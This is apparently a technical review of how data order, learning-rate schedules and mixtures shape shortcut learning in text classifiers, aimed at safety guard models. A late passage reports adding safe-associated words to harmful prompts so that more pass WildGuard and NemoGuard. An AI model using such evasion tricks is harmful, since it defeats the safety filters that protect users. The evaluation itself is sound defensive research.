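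Part of the effect could be recency, as learners do better on what they practised last. Recency can't fully explain the effect in people, because those who saw the exceptions late also did better on the six rule-following bugs. Rubruck and colleagues argue that a learner who has settled on one feature represents the others only weakly, and that seeing many exceptions close together strengthens those representations again. As this account predicts, people who had first practised a simpler task benefited more from the late exceptions.

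The task is also much easier than judging intent. A learner can memorise the only two exceptions, and the test used the same eight bugs as training, whereas a guard has to handle minority examples it has never seen. Each network had a fixed learning rate, and the researchers added noise to the hidden units, partly because earlier work suggested that order matters more under noise. Still, showing the exceptions late helped in 34 of the 35 combinations of noise and learning rate they tried.

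### An uninformative cue at the start

The opposite approach is to start with data in which the shortcut is useless. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using CIFAR-10 photographs with an artificial texture laid over each image. The data differed between runs, so this is not a pure test of order, but it shows how long the benefit of starting with such data can last.

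During the first stage of training, one group of networks saw images in which the texture matched the object's class 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. For another group, it matched 75% of the time. When tested on images where texture and object disagreed, the first group classified 6.8% of them by texture and the second classified 74.7%.

The advantage did not last. After one pass through new data with a highly reliable texture, the first group followed the texture 82.7% of the time. After 48 passes, every network followed it on all the images.

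This result is some evidence against the idea that learning the core feature first protects against a later shortcut, though these networks had not learned the core feature well. After the first stage they identified the object on only 30.5% of the conflicting images, so their margins were probably small and training still pushed them strongly toward using the texture.

The protection held up better on simpler images of digits. A small attention-based network first trained on images with a 25% reliable texture still classified 95.4% of conflicting images correctly after fine-tuning on biased data, compared with 48.0% when the texture had been perfectly reliable from the start. A balanced first stage therefore probably needs to last until the classifier judges intent well, and the later data still have to contain minority examples.

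### The same data under two learning-rate schedules

*Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (Chen, 2026) provides the cleanest evidence on why experiments on training order disagree. Chen fine-tuned a pretrained 7-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. Half the problems had the usual answers, and the other half had answers that were one too high. Nothing in a problem indicated which convention applied.

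Chen arranged the same data in ten orders. One mixed the two halves of the data in every batch, one presented all of one half before the other, and the rest alternated the halves in blocks. Chen trained on each order with both a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero, and a constant learning rate, using three random seeds for each combination.

The table shows how often the model used the second half's convention, as a share of the answers that fitted either convention.

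| Arrangement | Cosine decay | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed in every batch | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Blocks of 9 steps | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Blocks of 27 steps | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Blocks of 54 steps | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| One half, then the other | 0.87 | 0.85 |

When the learning rate decayed, all the arrangements except the last gave similar results. When it was constant, longer blocks made the model favour whichever convention came last. The sum of the model's accuracies on the two conventions varied far less than the balance between them, so a test that accepted answers in either convention would not have shown the effect.

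Chen explains this with a bound. When the two halves are equal in size and the run ends after a whole number of alternations, it is:

effect of order ≤ ½ × length of one full alternation × largest lasting influence of any moment

The lasting influence of a training step depends on its learning rate, how much of the step survives later training, and how strongly the two halves conflict. With a decaying rate, later training largely overwrites the large early steps, and the last steps survive but are tiny. With a constant rate, the last steps are both large and permanent. The bound predicts the direction of the difference but not its size.

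If the model finishes one half before starting the other, the alternation is as long as the whole run, so the bound no longer rules out a large effect. Under the cosine schedule, the learning rate also returned to its peak when the second half began, which gave this arrangement an advantage. In a separate control, restarting the schedule without changing the order changed the share by 0.12. The last two rows of the cosine column differ by 0.38, so the restart probably explains some of that gap but not most of it.

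When Chen marked each problem with the convention it used, the effect of order fell from about five times the noise level to almost nothing. Majority and minority examples similarly have opposite labels for the word "weapon", but a request's intent determines which label is right, as the marker did. A guard whose pretrained model already represents intent clearly may therefore be much less sensitive to order than Chen's model was without the marker. Some sensitivity would probably remain, because intent is harder to read than an explicit marker.

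### The learning rate as a weight on each example

Pretraining experiments show the same interaction on a larger scale. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. Sorting clearly helped when the learning rate was constant. It helped less under the usual decaying schedules, and less still when the decay was longer or ended at a lower rate.

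The proposed explanation is that the learning rate scales each example's influence, so the best text, which came last, when the rate was low, had little effect. Letting the rate fall only to about a third of its peak and averaging the model weights from the last part of training restored the benefit of putting the best text last. With both changes, this ordering beat standard shuffled training by an average of 1.64% across a set of benchmarks.

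Changing the learning rate schedule can reverse which order is better. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) continued training language models on web text plus a fixed amount of mathematical text. If the learning rate fell throughout, the models did better on mathematics when the mathematical text came earlier, mixed with web text. If the rate was constant, they did better when all the mathematical text came at the end.

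In all 19 sets of runs that varied when the learning rate began to decay, the best results came from keeping the rate high for some time after the mathematical text was introduced and lowering it only near the end. The best decay covered between the last 10% and the last 40% of the period with mathematical text.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tried one block of high-quality data at ten positions in training and also found that the best position depends on the learning-rate schedule. All three pretraining studies measured loss or general ability, so they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. The same mechanism should still apply, because the learning rate scales the update from a minority example as it does any other.

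### Order without pretraining

The strongest effect of order comes from a network with no pretraining. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, using only 0.3% of the possible inputs.

When LeDoux reshuffled the examples before every pass, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. With two orders that stayed the same in every pass, accuracy reached 99.5%, after 487 passes for one and 659 for the other. One of these orders had a deliberate structure, and the other was a single random shuffle. Another structured order prevented learning altogether.

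The proposed mechanism is the effect of each update on the next gradient. If the network trains on batch A and then on batch B, with learning rate η:

gradient on B after A ≈ gradient on B before A − η · H_B · gradient on A

H_B describes how the gradient on B changes as the weights move. Swapping A and B changes the last term. When the examples are reshuffled before each pass, this term points in different directions from pass to pass, so its effects mostly cancel. They can add up over hundreds of passes if the order repeats.

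Guards normally train for a few passes over shuffled data, so this kind of build-up is unlikely to affect them. Chen offers a second reason why the two studies differ. Order can influence everything a network learns when it starts from random weights, but a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs, so order can affect only what it still has to learn. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two experiments also differ in task, length and whether the order repeats.

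Pretraining probably doesn't settle how much a safety classifier's verdict should depend on the word "weapon" and how much on intent. Strong pretraining may therefore reduce the effect of training order on the classifier's general ability more than it reduces the effect on shortcut reliance.

### Late minority examples and a falling learning rate

These results suggest a more exact prediction for the 10,000 sorted requests. In the one-pass schedule, all 500 minority examples arrive in the last tenth of training. That tenth gets 10% of the total step size at a constant learning rate, 1% if the rate falls linearly to zero, and about 0.16% under a cosine schedule. The minority examples should therefore have roughly a sixtieth as much influence under the cosine schedule as at a constant rate.

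Showing the minority examples last, when the learning rate is low, is probably the worst way to order the data. The classifier learns the shortcut while the learning rate is high, and the examples that contradict it arrive when each update can barely change the classifier. Shuffling the data avoids this problem because some minority examples then appear at every learning rate.

The same order could work well if the learning rate is still high in the last stage, because the setting would then resemble the bug experiment, where late exceptions reduced reliance on the rule. A developer can keep the rate high by restarting the schedule for the last stage or by delaying the decay until the minority examples have appeared. Two-phase fine-tuning on minority examples works in a similar way. A very short last stage might still fail, because the classifier could memorise the 500 examples before it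 learns to use intent.

To test this, one could train the same guard on sorted and shuffled data, using three learning-rate schedules for each: a constant rate, a single decay, and a decay that restarts for the last stage. The counterfactual test for "weapon" would then show whether the effect of sorting depends on the schedule. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) recommends pairing such runs by random seed and recording whether the optimiser's running averages carry over between stages.

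Whether the developer resets Adam's running averages between stages could change the result. With common settings, Adam's average of past gradients has a half-life of about 7 steps, but its average of squared gradients, which it uses to scale the steps, has a half-life of about 700. After nine stages without minority examples, the gradients would be small, so the second average would be small too. The first minority examples would then produce unusually large steps if the averages carry over, but steps of normal size if the developer resets them.

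## What experiments on text classifiers show

Two text classifiers trained on the same data can rely on a shortcut to very different degrees, probably in part because they saw the examples in a different random order. Choosing which examples come late in training has more predictable effects. Most of this evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 Google language model whose base version has about 110 million parameters, far fewer than most current guard models.

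### Word overlap and the HANS test

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The MNLI dataset contains about 393,000 training pairs for this task, labelled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The correct label depends on what the sentences mean, but it also correlates with surface cues. For example, if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the label in MNLI is usually "entailment".

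*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test called HANS to detect reliance on this cue. One kind of pair has the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor". The two sentences contain the same words, but the first does not imply the second.

HANS contains 30,000 pairs with complete overlap, and "entailment" is the right answer for half of them. A model that relies only on overlap answers "entailment" every time, so it gets the misleading half wrong and scores 50%. If a model scores 58% overall and gets every true entailment right, it gets only 16% of the misleading pairs right.

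In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs with complete overlap that are labeled "entailment" and 261 that are not. Overlap is therefore right 89% of the time, about as often as "weapon" in the earlier example. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the cue than they appear, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation.

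The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned had 0% accuracy on sentence pairs with swapped subject and object. Other researchers had found that BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, so the model probably had the information it needed. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data reduced the errors. McCoy and colleagues therefore mainly blame the original training data, which did little to train the model to use that information.

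### One hundred runs on the same data

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and made three passes through the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the classifier head, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

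On ordinary MNLI test pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs with swapped subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66.2%. HANS has 1,000 such pairs, so chance in the choice of test pairs can't explain a range this wide. A developer comparing the models on ordinary data would have had almost no reason to prefer one to another.

On average, two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the ordinary test pairs. Performance was also fairly consistent on five of the six main HANS categories. The large differences appeared in the sixth, which contains misleading pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise.

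The range in accuracy may also exaggerate the differences in shortcut reliance. Suppose overlap adds 4 to the score for "entailment" in two models, and a swapped subject and object subtracts 3.5 in one model and 4.5 in the other. The first model gets every swapped pair wrong and the second gets every one right, although both rely on overlap equally. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) found some support for this in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*. Their fine-tuned BERT could separate true entailments from misleading pairs in HANS, but only with a much higher threshold for "entailment" than the usual 0.5. Small differences between runs could therefore move many pairs across the threshold.

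### Models in separate basins

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined whether these 100 models had settled in different regions of the loss landscape. They looked for barriers on the straight line between each pair of models, as in the earlier experiments on linear connectivity. They grouped models separated by low barriers into clusters, which they call basins.

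The models formed two clusters. The 12 models in the smaller cluster got an average of 9.6% of the misleading word-overlap pairs right, compared with 30.1% in the larger cluster. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the smaller cluster's average accuracy was only half a point lower, at 83.9% against 84.4%.

Even the larger cluster did worse than chance on the misleading pairs. Its models tended to make a different mistake and accept any complete clause of the premise as true. Given "If the artist slept, the actor ran", they may conclude that the artist slept. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the larger cluster had learned something about sentence structure, while the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words. The two clusters therefore learned different shortcuts, and neither fully learned the task.

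Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another 100 BERT models to recognise duplicate questions and compared them at three points in training to see whether more training would move models out of the worse basin. Some models near the edge of that basin drifted towards the better one, but those near its centre moved further in, which suggests that more training of the same kind would not have helped them.

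This is evidence that an early difference can persist, but the difference in behaviour on this task was small. The two clusters scored 43.6% and 42.4% on a test with misleading word overlap. The much larger gap on HANS came from the MNLI models, which the researchers did not track during training in the same way.

Two models with a barrier on the straight line between them can still be connected by a curved path. Juneja and colleagues easily found such paths, with nearly constant loss, between models in different clusters. Training could in principle follow one, but a flat loss would not push the model along it.

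#### Longer pretraining and a different start

The clusters did not appear in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer and with a slightly different objective. RoBERTa models fine-tuned on MNLI also did considerably better on HANS. Barriers of similar height still separated some of these models, but the models did not fall into clear groups.

Juneja and colleagues also weakened the clustering in BERT by first training only the classifier head and then the whole network. Training the head alone is a convex problem, so all the runs should reach roughly the same head before the rest of the network begins to change. The barriers became much lower, but accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs shifted only slightly. A developer could therefore use this method to make runs more alike, but it is unlikely to remove the shortcut.

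### Separating data order from the starting weights

We can't tell from the 100 BERT runs how much of the variation came from order, because the starting weights of the head changed too. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination of 25 sets of starting head weights and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and with 15 of each on a larger one, for a total of 2,100 runs.

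The table shows the standard deviation of the validation score, in points on a scale where a perfect score is 100.

| Task | Training examples | Everything varies | Same head, different orders | Same order, different heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Inference (RTE) | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

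Changing only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both the order and the head, and so did changing only the head. Each can come close to the total because the outcome depended largely on the combination of head and order. An order that worked well with one head could work badly with another.

Dodge and colleagues also report that some orders were better than others on average. The difference between the best and worst order was statistically significant on every dataset, but this test overstates the evidence, because the best and worst of 25 orders are likely to differ a lot even if all the orders are equally good. Some runs on the three small datasets also failed to learn the task, which explains part of the variation there. On the sentiment data, where the spread was much smaller, order seemed to matter more than the head's initial weights.

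These scores come from ordinary validation data, so they do not show whether order changes which shortcuts a model uses. Two smaller results are closer to that question. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 BERT models to judge whether sentences are grammatical, using software that varied only the data order. Barriers separated only one model from the rest. It scored about the same as the others on ordinary test sentences, but 2.6 standard deviations above their average on sentences from linguistics papers that were not in the training data. So reshuffling alone seems able to produce a model that generalises differently, though one case in 48 is weak evidence of how often this happens.

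The other result comes from image models. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tests whether networks can learn to judge if two objects are the same. Its fine-tuning runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in how the program divided the data into batches. For two combinations of model and training set, most of the five runs did well on three new kinds of image, while one or two did much worse on all three. This comparison isolates the effect of order, but it has few runs and involves no known shortcut.

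Pretraining adds further variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times with different starting weights and data orders. Fine-tuned models that shared a pretraining run agreed on 88% of the misleading HANS pairs, while those from different runs agreed on 82%. Fine-tuning a single released model many times therefore reveals only part of the possible variation.

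### High or low path dependence

AI alignment researchers disagree about how much path dependence to expect in neural networks generally. If it is high, developers could detect some problems partway through training and fix them early, but if it is low, what they find or change early may not last.

One argument for high path dependence is gradient starvation, in which features learned early weaken the training signal for others. Arguments against it are that large networks can reach a good solution in many ways and that later learning may replace earlier learning. Language models of many sizes also develop induction heads, components that help them continue repeated patterns, at about the same point in training. This suggests that at least some features appear regardless of the details of the run.

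The BERT experiments are evidence that path dependence can be high. Models trained on identical data behaved differently on HANS, the MNLI models formed two clusters, and some of the models for duplicate questions became more firmly part of their cluster as training went on. But the same 100 BERT models were almost interchangeable on ordinary MNLI pairs. A model's path dependence can therefore be higher where several rules fit the data about equally well than where the data determine the answer.

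The weaker clustering in RoBERTa, and in BERT models whose heads were trained first, suggests that path dependence varies with the training process. A guard built on a much more heavily pretrained model may be less path-dependent than BERT. This would not necessarily make the guard safer, because if the data strongly favour a shortcut, low path dependence means that every run learns it.

Even when results vary widely between runs, a developer also may not be able to steer them. The 100 BERT runs used random orders, and nothing known in advance identified the good ones. If the effect of an order depends on the head's initial weights, as in the experiments by Dodge and colleagues, an order that worked well with one head may not help with another. Training several safety classifiers and testing each for known shortcuts would be more reliable than searching for a good order.

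### Shortcuts that appear early in training

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, argue that text classifiers learn shortcuts within the first few steps of training. They used this idea to give every training example a shortcut score with two parts:

- **Word statistics.** The first part checks whether one of the two words that most influenced the model's prediction is among the top 5% of words associated with a label. On MNLI, these are often words such as "not", along with numbers and punctuation.
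- **Early learning.** The second part compares the model after its first pass through the data with the finished model. An example scores high if both give it the same label for similar reasons, meaning that they rely on the same words to a similar degree.

To test whether models learn high-scoring examples first, Du and colleagues split MNLI into two halves by this score, trained on one half before the other, and checked accuracy ten times during the first pass. Training on the high-scoring half quickly improved accuracy on ordinary validation data, but accuracy fell when the low-scoring half followed.

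The finding that the model learns these examples quickly is partly circular, which weakens it as evidence, because the second part of the score is already higher for examples whose predictions settle early. In the reported training settings, BERT's weights also stayed fixed during the first pass, so the experiment probably shows how quickly the classifier on top of BERT learned rather than how fine-tuning changed BERT itself.

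#### Softer targets for shortcut examples

Du and colleagues then used the scores to discourage confident predictions on shortcut examples. They trained a first model in the usual way, softened its predictions, and used them as targets for a second model. For an example with shortcut score b, the softened probability of each label is:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 − b)

A score of 0 leaves the target unchanged, a score of 0.5 changes probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% to about 83%, 8% and 8%, and a score of 1 makes all three labels equally likely. The second model's loss gives these targets a weight of 80% and the original labels 20%. As with the margin-control losses described earlier, becoming very confident on examples that a shortcut already classifies correctly reduces the loss less.

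HANS accuracy rose from 52.2% to 58.0%, while ordinary MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. But when Du and colleagues assigned the same scores to random examples, HANS accuracy reached 55.3%, so more than half of the gain may come from softer targets in general. Using only the early-learning part of the score gave 56.4%, about one point more than random assignment. On MNLI pairs that models cannot easily solve from the hypothesis alone, the real scores raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and the randomly assigned scores lowered it by the same amount. The scores seem to contain useful information, but the evidence that early learning identifies shortcuts is modest.

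#### Shortcut examples first

One baseline in the same study directly tests presentation order. Du and colleagues trained a classifier on examples ordered from easiest to hardest, as measured by the confidence of a model designed to capture only the shortcuts. They used the same examples as for the standard model and gave none of them extra weight.

On MNLI, this order raised HANS accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, it raised accuracy by 1.4 and 1.9 points on two test sets where the dataset's word shortcuts fail, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.9 points.

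Each figure is an average of only three runs, which is few for HANS because scores on it vary widely between seeds. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports standard deviations of about 3 to 4 points for several BERT training methods. The HANS gain alone could therefore be chance. The stronger evidence is that the sorted order improved scores on all eight shortcut tests across two datasets and two models, while lowering all four ordinary scores.

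The direction of this result matches the experiment on bugs in the previous section, where learners relied least on a simple rule when the exceptions came late. The drop in ordinary accuracy may come from the same recency effect, since the model ends each pass on examples where the shortcut helps least. This drop affects the common cases that a deployed guard would mostly see.

### A second stage on forgettable examples

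Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues changed the end of training more. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI for three passes, then on a selected set of examples for three more at a lower learning rate. They wanted this set to contain many minority examples without having to name the shortcut in advance.

To find the forgettable examples, they trained a much weaker model that represents each sentence as an average of its words, ignoring word order. They recorded which training examples this model classified correctly after each pass. An example counts as forgettable if the model never gets it right, or gets it right and later gets it wrong. Because the weak model relies mostly on individual words, forgettable examples should often be the ones where simple word cues are misleading.

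This selected 63,390 forgettable examples, about 16% of the training set. Words such as "not" and "never" appeared in 31.5% of contradictions in MNLI but only 10.4% of other pairs. Among the forgettable examples, they appeared in 9.9% of contradictions and 11.5% of other pairs. Word overlap also no longer predicted entailment in these examples. The second stage therefore resembled the earlier case, in which a cue still appears but no longer predicts the label.

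The table compares accuracy in percent after different kinds of training.

| Training | Ordinary MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| All, then 63,390 random examples | 84.3 | 63.6 |
| All, then 63,390 forgettable examples | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Forgettable examples only | 68.2 | 55.4 |
| One stage, with more weight on hard examples | 83.5 | 69.2 |

The second stage of training, on the forgettable examples, raised HANS accuracy by 7.6 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.3 points. A second stage on random examples hardly helped, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. Training only on the forgettable examples gave poor results on both tests, which suggests that the model needed to learn the general task before it could benefit from them.

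Part of the gain came from a change in the threshold. After the second stage, the best cut-off for "entailment" on HANS was 0.5, whereas the standard model's was much higher. A model could achieve this just by answering "entailment" less often, but that would also cause errors on the half of HANS where entailment is correct. The higher overall score therefore shows that the model's answers really improved, but not how much less its output scores depend on overlap.

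#### Results on other shortcuts

The method also worked on two other tasks. On duplicate-question detection, accuracy on pairs with misleading word overlap rose from 34.5% to 48.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.0%. On FEVER, accuracy on the two shortcut tests rose by 3.3 and 2.3 points, and ordinary accuracy rose by one point, so a second stage doesn't always reduce it.

Larger and better pretrained models started with higher HANS scores but still benefited. The large version of XLNet, another language model, rose from 76.1% to 83.1%.

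However, the second stage helped only against shortcuts that the weak model had used. It did not improve results on several other difficult inference tests, including the MNLI pairs that models cannot easily solve from the hypothesis alone. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead selected forgettable examples with a weak model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on those pairs rose from 76.5% to 78.0%. Similarly, a guard developer who used a word-based model to choose the second-stage examples might reduce reliance on the word "weapon" but leave a shortcut based on prompt length or format.

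#### Order or mixture

These results are good evidence that later training can reduce reliance on a shortcut the model has already learned, but much weaker evidence that it matters whether the minority examples come late. The model saw each forgettable example six times and every other example three times, so the forgettable examples rose from 16% to about 28% of what it saw. A proper control would give them the same share in one shuffled run.

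The last row of the table comes close to this control. It shows an earlier method that trains in a single stage and gives more weight throughout to examples on which a shortcut-only model does badly. This method scored 1.3 points lower on HANS than the two-stage method and 0.4 points higher on ordinary accuracy. Its weights came from a model designed around known shortcuts, so the two methods differ in more than order. Still, the small gap suggests that much of the benefit comes from giving minority examples more influence, whether or not they come last.

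Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, also changes the mixture. It trains a first model briefly, finds the examples this model gets wrong, and trains a second model from the original starting weights with those examples counting more. The second model never goes through the first stage, so it has no earlier shortcut to unlearn. If this worked as well as giving the first model a second stage of training, the order of the stages would matter little.

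The available comparison does not settle this, because the methods come from different studies. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained models for natural language inference on MNLI and tested them on SNLI, a similar dataset, Just Train Twice lowered BERT's accuracy from 80.1% to 75.4% and RoBERTa's from 84.3% to 81.9%. They left the method out of their tests on toxic comments because standard BERT made errors on only about 3% of the examples, too few for it to work.

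A large guard could have the same problem, since it may get nearly every training example right, including minority examples it has memorised, and its mistakes would then be a poor guide to the shortcut. In the experiments by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, examples that BERT itself found forgettable helped less (a HANS score of 68.9%) than those from the weak word-based model (70.5%). A developer may therefore do better to find the minority examples with a small, deliberately limited model and then train a stronger model on them.

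### Shortcuts in newer studies

BERT and XLNet are old models, and better pretraining has made some of their shortcuts less of a problem. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose possible shortcuts in MNLI and kept ten that reliably occurred with a label. They then edited each cue out of test pairs, trying to keep the meaning the same, and measured how the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT used nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the remaining cue, although it was strongly associated with "contradiction", so a strong correlation in the training data does not prove that a classifier relies on the cue.

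With standard fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS and BERT about 52%. But RoBERTa was slightly worse at judging toxicity in comments that mention demographic groups, with 55.7% accuracy on the worst group against BERT's 59.0%. Longer pretraining may help a model use word order without reducing its reliance on group names that often appear in toxic comments.

Writing style can also be a shortcut. In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) rewrote film reviews so that 90% of the positive ones used Gen Z slang and 90% of the negative ones used Shakespearean English. When a review's style and opinion didn't match this pattern, BERT's accuracy on the worst group was about 27%. The accuracy of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, was nearly zero when it classified each review by choosing the label that made the text more probable.

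On toxic comments, versions of GPT-2 that read the text before predicting a label did much better than this near-zero result. Guards such as Qwen3Guard also give their verdict after the text, so that result probably doesn't carry over to them. Kasa and colleagues used a single seed for these text experiments, which is a serious limitation given how much BERT runs can differ.

#### Larger language models

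The most relevant recent test is *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned six models that could already follow instructions. The models came from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and had 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, about the same size as current guards.

In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct. The shortcut was an opinion stated alongside each solution, such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other task, the models decided whether a short biography described an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. During fine-tuning, one value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the examples with one label and 5% of those with the other. The test data reversed this relationship.

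Matton and colleagues measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used only the shortcut would score about 0.05 on the reversed data. The table shows averages over the six models when fine-tuned on the label alone.

| Training | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
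| No fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning with a 95% shortcut | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The models still learned shortcuts. On the occupation task, biased fine-tuning made a fairly good classifier worse than guessing. The test is harsh because few real datasets reverse a correlation so completely, but a guard could face something similar if attackers avoid the words it associates with harm.

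The mathematics task shows that a later training stage can reduce a shortcut learned earlier. Before any fine-tuning, the models followed the stated opinion almost completely, probably because of pretraining or instruction tuning. Balanced fine-tuning raised their score from 0.11 to 0.79. The opinions still appeared in the fine-tuning data but no longer predicted the label, as with the forgettable examples in MNLI.

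The remaining gap to a perfect score does not measure how much of the old habit survived, because judging mathematical solutions is itself difficult. Matton and colleagues also varied the mixture of examples but not their order.

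## Shortcuts found in guard models and what they cost under distribution shift

Researchers have found safety classifiers that rely on identity terms, keywords and refusal phrases. In each case, a correlation in the training data could explain the shortcut without any effect of training order. However, these studies did not compare training orders, so order could still have made the shortcuts stronger or weaker.

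### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

The oldest well-known case comes from classifiers of toxic comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, and the networks learned the shortcut even though over 40% of those comments contradicted it.

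To test whether the data caused the bias, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 Wikipedia passages to the training data. These passages contained the affected terms and were almost all harmless. For a control, they added 4,620 random passages instead. They trained the classifier ten times on each dataset and measured how far the false-positive rate for each identity term was from the overall rate. The sum of these differences fell from 74 to 53 with the targeted passages but rose to 78 with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

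This is good evidence that the content of the data causes part of the bias, since both versions received the same amount of extra text. Most of the bias remained, possibly because the new passages came from an encyclopedia. A network could learn that encyclopedic prose is harmless and still treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity in a comment. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) also found that a later version of the classifier behind Perspective, a comment-scoring service, had less of this bias than the first version but still had some.

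Very simple models learn such shortcuts too. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a logistic regression on the word counts of film reviews. The model gave "spielberg" a large positive weight and gave "seagal", an action-film actor's name, a more negative weight than "failure". Logistic regression has a convex loss, so training order can hardly explain these weights.

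An identity term can also be relevant to the correct label. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, distinguish between a word's sufficiency and its necessity. A word is sufficient for a verdict if its presence tends to produce that verdict whatever the rest of the text says, and necessary if replacing it tends to change the verdict. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have low sufficiency, because mentioning women isn't hateful, but fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech. A classifier that ignored identity terms would therefore make new mistakes.

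### Keywords in current guards

Tasawong and colleagues looked for words that go with a label in the training data of current guards. They ranked words by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) is how often the word w and the label y occur together, p(y | w) is how often the label is y when the word is present, and p(y) is how often the label is y overall. In the "weapon" data, counted by request and with natural logarithms, "weapon" scores 0.45 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.26, for the harmful label. A word that appears in five harmful requests and no harmless ones is a more reliable sign of harm, but it scores only about 0.003. The measure therefore favours common words, which also affect more training examples.

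WildGuard, one of the guards, has 7 billion parameters. In its training data, the five items most associated with the safe label are the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Many of the training prompts are synthetic, and the harmless ones tend to be questions while the harmful ones tend to be commands. The shortcut is the form of a request rather than its topic.

Tasawong and colleagues tested whether guards use such words by giving WildGuard and NemoGuard random strings of words associated with the harmful label. Both guards rejected more strings as the strings got longer, and rejected fewer when the words were drawn from the whole vocabulary. Random strings have no clear intent, so this test can't measure how much keywords affect a guard's decisions relative to intent.

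In a test that is more informative on that point, the researchers added words associated with the safe label to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then accepted 20 of them, up from about 5, and NemoGuard accepted 135, up from about 40. The earlier counts are estimated from the guards' recall on this test set. The added words clearly had an effect, but both guards still rejected at least 80% of the prompts.

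#### Six test sets

A guard model that relies on a keyword shortcut should perform worse when the words in new data no longer go with the same labels. Tasawong and colleagues compared WildGuard's performance on six test sets with the share of safe-associated and harmful-associated words in each. In the table, precision is the share of rejected prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard rejects. All figures are percentages.

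| Data | Safe-associated words in harmless prompts | Harmful-associated words in harmless prompts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0 | 16.5 | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4 | 13.2 | 98.4 | 91.5 |
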